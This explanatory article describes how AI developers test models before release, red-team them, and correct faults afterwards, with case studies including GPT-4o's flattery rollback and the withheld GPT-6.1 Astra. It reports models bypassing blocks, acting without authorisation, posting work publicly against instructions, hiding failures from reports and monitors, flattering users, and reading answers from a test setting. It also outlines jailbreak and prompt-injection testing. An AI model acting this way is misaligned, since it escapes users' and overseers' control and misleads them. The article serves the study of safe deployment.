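# Testing generative AI models before release and correcting them when errors are found

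## How a generative model is trained, released and changed

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request, called a prompt. ChatGPT, the chat service of the American company OpenAI, runs on such models. Developers test a model before they release it. When they or users find an error, the developers can hold the model back, change its training data and train it again, or alter the existing model. The right choice depends largely on how the error arose, which depends on how developers make these models.

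Developers train a generative model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple processing units in which every connection has a strength, called its "weight". During training, an algorithm works through an immense number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network's output misses its target. The result is a file of billions of numbers. No line in that file governs medical advice or politeness, so a developer cannot find and rewrite a faulty line as a programmer would in ordinary software.

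### The training stages

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The developer collects a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of *T* tokens, the aim is to make this sum as large as possible, in the form that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

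*P* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula has no term for truth, so if a web page contains a wrong number, training raises the probability of that number just as it would for the right one. Pre-training can also use pictures or audio.

Pretraining produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as having "knowledge without behavior". The model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Later stages, called post-training, shape how it responds.

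Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer supplies example prompts with the responses it wants and trains the model to predict each response from its prompt. *Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that human labellers wrote the responses for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Now other models often write them, and the model being trained can learn their mistakes.

A preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt with the better one marked, carries less information. Developers can use such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer, and then use its scores in reinforcement learning. Or they can train the main model towards the marked response without a reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation. Either way, the mark does not record why one response was better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*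 (2026) adds that a simple comparison may not show how strong the preference was, and that a model that marks the responses may pass on its own biases.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and a reward signal scores them. A common method has the model write a group of *G* responses to the same prompt and compares each score *r* with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

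Training makes responses with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. The score can come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, tests that code must pass, or another model that judges quality.

Most companies keep the details of their training private. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that published the data and the checkpoints (saved copies of the model at successive points in training) for its Olmo 3 family. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give these amounts for the version with 32 billion weights that reasons step by step before it answers:

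| Stage | What the model trains on | What training favours | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, academic papers, code | The token that actually came next | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with wanted responses | The wanted response | About 2.25 million examples |
| Preference training | Pairs of responses | The response marked as better | 200,000 prompts |
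| Reinforcement learning | The model's own responses | A higher score from a checker or judge | About 105,000 prompts |

The first stage, with two shorter ones that complete the base model, took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised chips. All of post-training took about nine days. Ettinger and colleagues put the total cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues estimate it costs to develop a leading system from scratch. Correcting something in post-training therefore means repeating days of work, while correcting something in pre-training can mean repeating weeks of work and then post-training as well.

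Further training also has side effects, because every task uses the same weights. After the first release, the Olmo team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days. The model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

### From model to product

Users rarely interact with a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model (such as GPT-5) from the system built around it (such as ChatGPT), which adds parts such as a chat window, web access and filters. Some developers release the model's weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights and let people use the model over the internet, so they can replace it at any time. They do this routinely. Between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then one of the models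 in ChatGPT, each made up of smaller adjustments.

Faults can enter at five places, and developers can make corrections at each of them: the training data, the reward signal, the model's weights, the system prompt and the filters around the model.

Developers prepare the data before training the model on them. The Olmo team, for instance, took many fine-tuning responses from other developers' models and removed those in which the model identified itself as something other than Olmo. Otherwise, Olmo might well have learned to identify itself by the wrong name.

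The reward signal is harder to inspect, since a score can look sensible and still favour the wrong thing. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o began to flatter users and to validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable responses. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

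Problems in the data or the reward end up in the weights. A model can also develop faults that no bad example caused, because it may produce the right outputs in training for reasons that fail in new situations. Developers can change the weights by further training or directly. For example, the Olmo team made its final fine-tuned checkpoint by taking a weighted average of two other checkpoints.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the model receives along with the user's words. It can come from the company that made the model or from another firm that builds a product on it. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI's instructions override the firm's, and the firm's override the user's. A system prompt is quick to change. Late on the Sunday after the flattering update, OpenAI edited the system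 prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block what they recognise as harmful, without changing the model itself. A badly set filter is itself a fault, since it may block harmless requests or let harmful ones through.

### What counts as an error

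Four kinds of error come up again and again in work on testing and repair, and they call for different tests.

A model may state something false or comply with a harmful request, such as one for help with a violent act. It may also respond in an unwanted style, the best-known example being flattery. A model that can operate a computer may take an action that the user did not authorise. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to tidy the desktop and it deletes all the files. Testing a model on questions with known answers will catch many false statements, but it will not show whether the model takes unauthorised actions.

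An output is an error only relative to some standard. False statements can be checked against facts, and responses to some harmful requests can be checked against the law. Flattery often violates neither, so the closest thing to a standard is the developer's published description of how the model should behave. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A response that first demands an ethical justification breaks OpenAI's rules, even though every sentence in it might be true and lawful, but another developer could reasonably want that response.

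OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that publishing the rules its models are meant to follow helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". The rules usually describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so some departures from them are expected. When training has taught a model something inconsistent with the rules, OpenAI treats that as a serious bug and may change either the model or the rules so that they agree. The second option is a little uncomfortable, because a developer that writes the rules can stop a behaviour from counting as an error by rewriting them, though publication at least makes the change visible. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the rules on 18 August 2026, partly to clarify how a model should handle a question that rests on a false premise. A response to such a question could have started or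 stopped counting as an error that day with no change in the model.

### A wrong drug dose

OpenAI lists incorrect medication dosages among the mistakes a model may make even when it has understood its task. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid fever medicine to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms, and the chatbot answers with ten times the correct dose. The standard for judging that answer is clear enough, but the cause of the error is unclear.

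A model may give a wrong figure for a medicine because itappeared in the pre-training data. For example, somebody may have misplaced a decimal point on a web page that other sites then copied. The base model, before any post-training, will then tend to complete a sentence about the medicine with the wrong number. The thorough remedy is to correct or remove the pages, go back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on them, and repeat all the later training.

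If the base model and the fine-tuned checkpoint both get the dose right and the error first appears after preference training, a wrongly marked pair is the more likely cause. A labeller may have compared a brisk response containing the wrong number with a cautious one containing the right number, and marked the brisk one as better. Pairs can also be wrongly marked without a labeller. Ettinger and colleagues took every preferred response from a large model and every rejected one from a much smaller model, reasoning that a model learns from the contrast in quality. The filters they describe for the preferred responses concern topic and model identity, so a pair in which the small model gave the better figure could pass through. The remedy is to reverse or delete the mark and train again from the checkpoint just before the preference stage. A single pair among 200,000 probably wouldn't change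 the dose the model gives, so the developer would have to look for many pairs in which a confident response was marked as better than a cautious one.

The third possibility is that the data is correct but incomplete. The model has seen plenty of adult doses but hardly any calculations by body weight, so it does those calculations badly. Such gaps are easy to leave. About 72% of the fine-tuning examples for the Olmo model are categorised as mathematics or coding, and no category covers medicine. Deleting data doesn't help here, and reinforcement learning may not either, since, as *What Broke & Why* puts it, it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If the model writes eight responses and all are wrong, each scores 0 and the average is 0, so the formula gives an *A* of 0 for every response and the model learns nothing from them. (The Olmo team discards such groups.) The developer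 has to write the missing examples, with the calculation set out, and fine-tune the model on them.

An error can also come from the model's instructions rather than the model itself. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot may give a wrong dose because the dose table in its system prompt contains a misprint. Without that system prompt, the model answers the same question correctly. Correcting the table takes minutes and needs no training, whereas retraining the model would leave the misprint in place.

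A filter that withholds every dose for a child would protect the parent in all four cases. It would also withhold correct doses and leave the fault uncorrected, so it is more of a stopgap while the developer looks for the cause. That search is often less straightforward than in this example. Outsiders have checkpoints to compare only for models as open as Olmo 3. Several causes can also combine, as they seem to have done in the flattering version of GPT-4o.

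Developers and researchers disagree about when someone should have caught the error and where to correct it. Some think the developer should have withheld the chatbot until it passed its tests, including red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make it fail. Others think that no laboratory would have thought of this parent's question, and that release to a limited group of users finds such errors sooner. To correct the error, some would fix the data and retrain the model, while others would change the finished model, for instance by unlearning, which makes it act as if it had never learned the wrong figure.

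## The view that a model should be withheld until it passes its tests

Some people think a developer should decide in advance what a model must and must not do, test the model against that standard, and keep it from users until the results are good enough.

People who hold this view argue that some harms can't be undone, so a developer who waits for users to report the first case has waited too long. If an assistant deletes the only copy of a company's records, releasing a better version next week doesn't bring them back. The same is true of private data that a model has sent to a stranger, or medicine that a child has already swallowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of one model, lists scenarios with much larger harms, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions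 of dollars.

Rollback, the usual remedy for a bad release, also requires the developer to have kept control of the weights. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't stop anyone from using the faulty one. The tests before release are therefore the last chance to keep a fault in such a model out of circulation.

The last argument for withholding a model is that errors do more harm and are harder to correct after release. Retraining takes about as long as it would have before, but by then companies have written system prompts around the model's behavior and users have acted on its wrong answers. A correction may break something they depend on. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o only after it had reached users.

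All of this assumes that tests can find the faults. The Astra card, which OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, shows how one developer now tries to find them. It mostly compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Fixed question sets and expert checks

The simplest pre-deployment evaluation uses a fixed set of prompts. The developer runs the model on all of them, and a grader (a person, or more often another model with fixed instructions) labels each response as acceptable or not. Because the prompts stay the same, the developer can rerun them after every change to see whether anything got worse.

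OpenAI builds its main test sets from real conversations that its existing models did not handle well. It runs them without the finished product's filters, which could hide the model's failures. It also counts refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. OpenAI suspects that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, are due to excessive refusals.

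The way a developer chooses the prompts affects the scores. One of OpenAI's sets contains jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give help that its training taught it to refuse. Astra refused 97.3% of those on high-risk biology and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Part of that gap comes from how the set was made, because other models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. A new model with just as many weaknesses would score better on such a set if its weaknesses were different. OpenAI warns that the low scores were to be expected. It also took half of the prompts from an attacking model whose output it had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise the attacks.

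Question sets also become less useful over time. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

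In spot checks, experts examine far fewer cases, but much more closely. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave one of Astra's responses full marks on a test of misuse, the first time any model had earned them. Its experts then read the response and questioned whether the plan would work in practice. In another check, OpenAI's security experts watched Astra attack a web browser without giving it any ideas. It broke in after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they had Astra attack that version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. An automatic score would have recorded the first success without revealing the problem with it. But experts can read only dozens of runs, perhaps hundreds, so they will rarely find a fault that appears once in ten thousand.

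### Red-teaming by people

In red-teaming, the testers go looking for failures instead of measuring how often they happen. A campaign usually goes like this:

1. The developer recruits testers who know the subject, or who are good at breaking software.
2. It defines the harm, in enough detail that two people would agree on whether a response counts.
3. The testers attack the model and keep a record of every attempt.
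4. They or a grader label the results, often by severity.
5. They report each success, with the steps needed to reproduce it, to the people who can correct it.

Microsoft has done this for longer than most companies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of a team that Microsoft set up in 2018 and that had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. For each finding, the team records the system, the person the testers were imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. That person can be an attacker or an ordinary user who comes across a failure by accident.

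"Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" begins with the lesson that testers should start from the harm a system could cause and work backwards to how it could happen. A model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping somebody write fiction. A small model that can't read an encoded message doesn't need testing against encoded attacks. While testing Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the company's red team found that the larger ones followed instructions better, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to talk into misbehaving.

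The second lesson is that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which usually need full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that usually refused harmful requests sent as text, but testers had much more success using images. They also advise attacking the whole product, since databases and filters have weaknesses of their own.

Their third lesson is that red-teaming is different from running a benchmark. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, but a model with new abilities may cause others. For example, the team connected a language model to speech software to see whether together they could run a spoken scam from start to finish. These lessons come from the team's experience, not from an experiment comparing methods. They are good evidence of what kinds of fault exist but weak evidence of how common each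 kind is.

OpenAI had four private companies attack Astra with its safeguards in place. Unlike ordinary users, the companies could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI judged a jailbreak first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and then by how much of the model's ability survived, because a jailbreak that also makes the model less capable is less dangerous. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks, though OpenAI may have applied a different standard or looked at an earlier stage in that search.

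### Red-teaming by models

Automated red-teaming replaces the human attacker with a model. The developer gives the attacking model a goal, and the attacker writes a prompt. The target model responds, a grader scores the response, and the attacker uses the score to write a better prompt. This cycle can run many thousands of times. One part of the automated work on Astra took about 200,000 chip-hours, counting only the chips that ran Astra. The attackers could often read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and OpenAI's internal safeguard rules.

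The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output. It depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If *p* is 1%, the formula gives 14% for 15 attempts and 63% for 100. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from failures, and some requests are harder than others.

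Two tests of Astra's resistance to prompt injection produced very different figures. In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while working for a user. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query, an attack success rate of 0.21%. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks of its own and estimated a success rate of 8.5% when the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario. The two figures are compatible because the tests used different attacks and counted successes differently, but someone who saw only OpenAI's figure would think Astra much safer than someone who saw only Gray Swan's. Comparing models on the same test is more informative, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on Gray Swan's test was 27.0%.

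A failure rate of zero isn't a realistic condition for release. OpenAI expects that some widely reusable jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise conclude that securing AI systems "will never be complete". They recommend automation because it covers more risks, but they consider people crucial. An automated attacker can only search for what its grader rewards, so a person must first identify the harm to test for.

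### Long conversations and tools

Some faults appear only over several replies. In a multi-turn test, a model plays the user and changes its approach after each answer. OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last reply, but its tests of conversations about mental health grade every reply. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports a worst-case result, in which the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* of an attacker's attempts.

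When a model can use tools, its actions matter more than its words. OpenAI tests models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, on ambiguous tasks that all have a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%. The rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0% when the models had the standing instructions that users get by default, which tell a model when to ask for approval. The instructions more than halved the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, without any change to its weights. Developers should probably run such tests with and without these instructions, to find out how much of a model's safety depends on them.

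Other tests put an obstacle in the model's way. In one, the model encounters a warning or a block on its access partway through a task and should respect it. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, the model's search tool is missing, and the grader checks whether the model discloses this in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI wrote the first of these tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra cannot have been trained on it.

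Small differences in wording can greatly change a test's result. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more explicitly. A developer who writes careful test instructions may therefore see much less misbehavior than its less careful users will. A model may also detect that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

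### Tests of dangerous ability

These tests measure what a model could do for somebody determined to misuse it, whether or not it would normally agree to help. The developer chooses an ability, finds out how well human experts perform, sets a threshold, and checks whether the model exceeds it. A model that refuses to answer looks less able than it is, so OpenAI either counts refusals as correct answers or tests a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse.

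Its published policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In biology, High roughly means that the model could help a novice create a known threat. Four tests bear on that level:

| What the test covers | Threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
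| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four thresholds are set at the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of other experts. The fourth is 80%, which is what the experts score when their most common answer to each question is used. Whether Astra exceeds that fourth threshold depends on how refusals are handled. OpenAI counted Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests and treated it as High.

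Setting a threshold requires judgement. OpenAI says that doing so "is difficult" for three new tests of the Critical level in biology, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A low score is also inconclusive, and OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompting or further training might bring out more ability.

Crossing a threshold also does not necessarily stop a release. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, which means, for example, that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI released it anyway, with stronger filters, monitoring, and restricted access to its most sensitive abilities. In this framework, the threshold determines which safeguards a model needs before release. Someone with a stricter view would say that a Critical model should be withheld. OpenAI holds that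 the model and its safeguards should be judged together, which makes the decision to release depend heavily on the tests of the safeguards.

### How grader errors enter

Nearly all these figures depend on a grader, and graders make mistakes. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its responses, that the grader overlooks a share *m* of the bad ones, and that it wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones. The test will then report

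$$p(1 - m) + (1 - p)f$$

If the true misbehaviour rate *p* is 0.1%, the miss rate *m* is 10% and the false-alarm rate *f* is 1%, the reported rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about eleven of every twelve flags are false. When faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than real ones. The top severity level of OpenAI's misbehaviour monitor has only ever gone off by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor.

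Some errors come from the grader, and others from the test itself. Graders of medical answers tend to give long ones higher scores because they are more likely to include something on the marking list, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. OpenAI also improved the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, because it did not reliably identify which flaw a model had used. On a protein test, some intermediate versions of Astra worked out how many answers were right from the name of a setting that the designers had left visible. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly.

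Automated red-teaming makes grader errors a bigger problem because the attacker keeps whatever the grader marks as a success. Over thousands of attempts, it collects the grader's mistakes along with the model's. People usually guard against this by reading a sample of the results. OpenAI did this for one test in which a monitoring model seemed to miss things, and found that most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader.

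### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

The model fell short because it sometimes acted without the user's permission and was not always honest about what it had and had not done. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) adds that the model had tried to use a tool or service without proper authorisation, and that some safety measures had worsened again after improving in GPT-6 Astra.

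The model had improved at working alone. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that people expected a major advance on GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks done without human help. According to Origo, OpenAI designed the model to keep going when it met an obstacle, and the problem arose partly from that improvement. An obstacle may be a technical failure, which the user wants the model to get past, or a deliberate restriction. Training that rewards finishing the task will favour getting past both unless it also teaches the difference. OpenAI had already described misbehaviour in coding as mostly eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It also considers false reports a plausible sign that a model puts finishing the task above other concerns, so false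 reporting and bypassing restrictions may well have the same cause.

The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. That suggests the model's gain in independence could not make up for its shortfall in obedience and honesty. But these news reports give no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell. The bar evidently allowed some failures, since less than four weeks earlier OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which tried to get round warnings in 19% of test runs. The Citizen also says that the UK institute found GPT-6.1 Astra more likely than its predecessors to launch simulated attacks, but this finding seems to come from the institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

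The decision did not stop the rest of the product line. A day later, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on a cheaper model from the same generation. In October, Origo wrote that OpenAI would not release this version of GPT-6.1 Astra but could train its base further, which might lead to later models. If the faults arose in post-training, reusing the base would spare OpenAI another round of pre-training.

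### Competition and the cost of delay

One objection to withholding is that the developer decides what counts as passing, runs most of the tests, and earns money only if the model passes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* describes growing pressure on OpenAI from cheaper models made by Chinese companies, Google and Meta. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models in September 2026, and GPT-6.1 Astra was due the next month.

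A developer in that position can weaken its criteria without openly abandoning them. It can call a threshold provisional, give outside testers little time, or accept a worse result and promise to do better. Astra's release offers some examples. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with the model and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought revealed less of its misbehaviour than its predecessor's had, which makes the model harder to monitor. It released Astra because it behaved better overall, and said it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is safe. It did not quantify the limit. Each of these choices may have been reasonable, but an outsider cannot tell whether a developer made them for good reasons or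 for convenience.

Defenders of withholding reply that this is a reason to set the criteria earlier and in public. Publishing a pass mark before training doesn't reduce the competition a developer faces, but it means the developer has to explain itself if it releases a model that missed the mark. Defenders can also point out that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in a crowded market, just before its own conference. I think this is only weak evidence for their view, because at the time Florida was suing OpenAI and Australia's prime minister had just disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had breached a government website. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have held the model back in a quieter month.

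The other objection is that delaying a model also delays its benefits. By OpenAI's own account, customers were using GPT-6 Astra within days of its release to find discrepancies in financial statements and to make better use of their chips. Those benefits can include safety. If OpenAI had held Astra back, its users would have stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol, which caused more than twice as many unwanted outcomes in the workplace tests and made more factual errors.

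The best reply to this is that the developer should compare a new model with the one people already use. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra had a good case for release, at least on those tests. GPT-6.1 Astra had a poor one, since it seems to have got worse at the behaviours its predecessor had improved. Withholding it left users with a somewhat less independent but better-behaved assistant. Withholding a model also only delays most of its benefits, while releasing it too early can do permanent harm, such as deleting an archive. This reply is weaker for abilities that people need urgently, such as finding security flaws before criminals do.

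In such cases the developer can withhold an ability instead of a whole model. One set of tasks involves proving that a software flaw is exploitable, which defenders do to decide what to repair first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% in the version that OpenAI gives to vetted security workers. Giving vetted workers a separate version is already a form of limited release, and it depends on choosing the first users well.

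## The view that limited release finds errors that laboratories miss

Other people think a developer should test a model but not wait for the tests to find everything. The developer should release the model to a few users, watch what happens, and then either give more people access or withdraw the model.

Supporters of limited release argue that testers can only test for what somebody has thought of. In 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group early access to a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Some people talked to the chatbot for two hours at a time. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions it could become repetitive or slip into a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft also hadn't fully foreseen that people would use a search tool for entertainment. An extra month of testing with short searches would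 probably not have found the problem.

Users also outnumber testers. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 test conversations. It is almost certain to appear in 100,000 real ones, although somebody still has to notice it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, so a trial with 1% of them would have included five million.

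### From GPT-2 to current practice

OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text model that it feared people would misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) calls the method staged release. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February and three larger ones over the following nine months. Between releases, it and its partners studied bias, misuse and ways to detect the model's output. Each release depended on the one before, and OpenAI wrote before the final one that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version with 774 million weights, could still change its plan to release the largest. Neither changed the plan. Other groups had by then released larger models of their own, so the delay may have done little to protect people.

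OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2, because it had published the weights. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights and let selected developers use the model over the internet. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says that the company detected and stopped hundreds of people and groups misusing it, often in ways it had not expected. It had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had limited the length of responses because it expected long false articles to be the main danger, but a pilot study found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. This is some of the best evidence for limited release, since OpenAI corrected its idea of what to guard against by observing real use, though the account is the company's own and gives few figures.

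OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls the company's current approach "iterative deployment". OpenAI now believes that AI advances in steps and that people learn from using each model how to make the next one safe, though it adds that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. If AI instead advanced in a sudden jump, people would learn little about dangerous models from using today's, and a developer should be very cautious, as OpenAI was with GPT-2.

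In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model sometimes worked around restrictions that would have made earlier models give up, and existing tests had not caught this behavior. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, since each action could look harmless alone. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored access.

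In one run during this internal release, the model went against instructions and posted its work on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

### How a limited release works

In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one, then compares the groups. Random assignment means that a difference too large to be chance probably comes from the new version. If each group has *n* users and a share *p* of them do something, such as returning the next day, the typical size of a chance difference (the standard error) is

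$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100,000 users in each group and a *p* of 50%, this is about 0.22 percentage points, so the developer can usually detect a change of one point. But this precision applies only to what the developer counts. OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two responses, and patterns of use, none of which directly measures whether a response was true. In the new Bing's first week, 71% of users gave its AI answers a thumbs-up. The same chatbot also made threatening comments to early users and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him.

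Opt-in early access relies on volunteers who know they are testing something and can describe what went wrong in their own words. They tend to be enthusiasts, so they may use the model differently from everyone else. A developer can also choose the first users itself, as OpenAI did when it gave vetted security workers a special version of GPT-6 Astra, but it may choose people who won't complain. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose the users, so that critics needn't fear losing access.

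Developers keep monitoring the model after release by reading user reports, tracking complaints and running automatic checks on conversations. They also need a way to reverse a bad change, and they can do so quickly only if they have kept a working earlier version and know which change to undo.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries changes on small "canary" groups first, but in August 2025 neither these groups nor its tests caught several faults that users were reporting. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the faults were in the software and servers that run Claude, so longer testing of the model itself would not have found them. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% at the worst hour. Anthropic's privacy rules also made the faults harder to find by limiting which conversations its engineers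 could read.

It had more trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. Together with the flattery case, these incidents give a rough idea of how long faults last in public use:

| Change | Released | Reversed or corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to GPT-4o | 25 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April | 3 |
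| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray foreign characters in Claude's responses | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code repeatedly losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit in Claude Code's system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

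Users noticed these faults when the companies' own checks had not, but their reports didn't necessarily lead to quick corrections. Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Laboratory tests were also useful. Anthropic had tried the length limit internally for several weeks without seeing a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one of them. The company has since promised to run the broader tests on every change to the system prompt, and to release more gradually any changes that could make Claude less capable.

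### The flattery case

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known test of limited release, partly because OpenAI described its own mistakes in detail.

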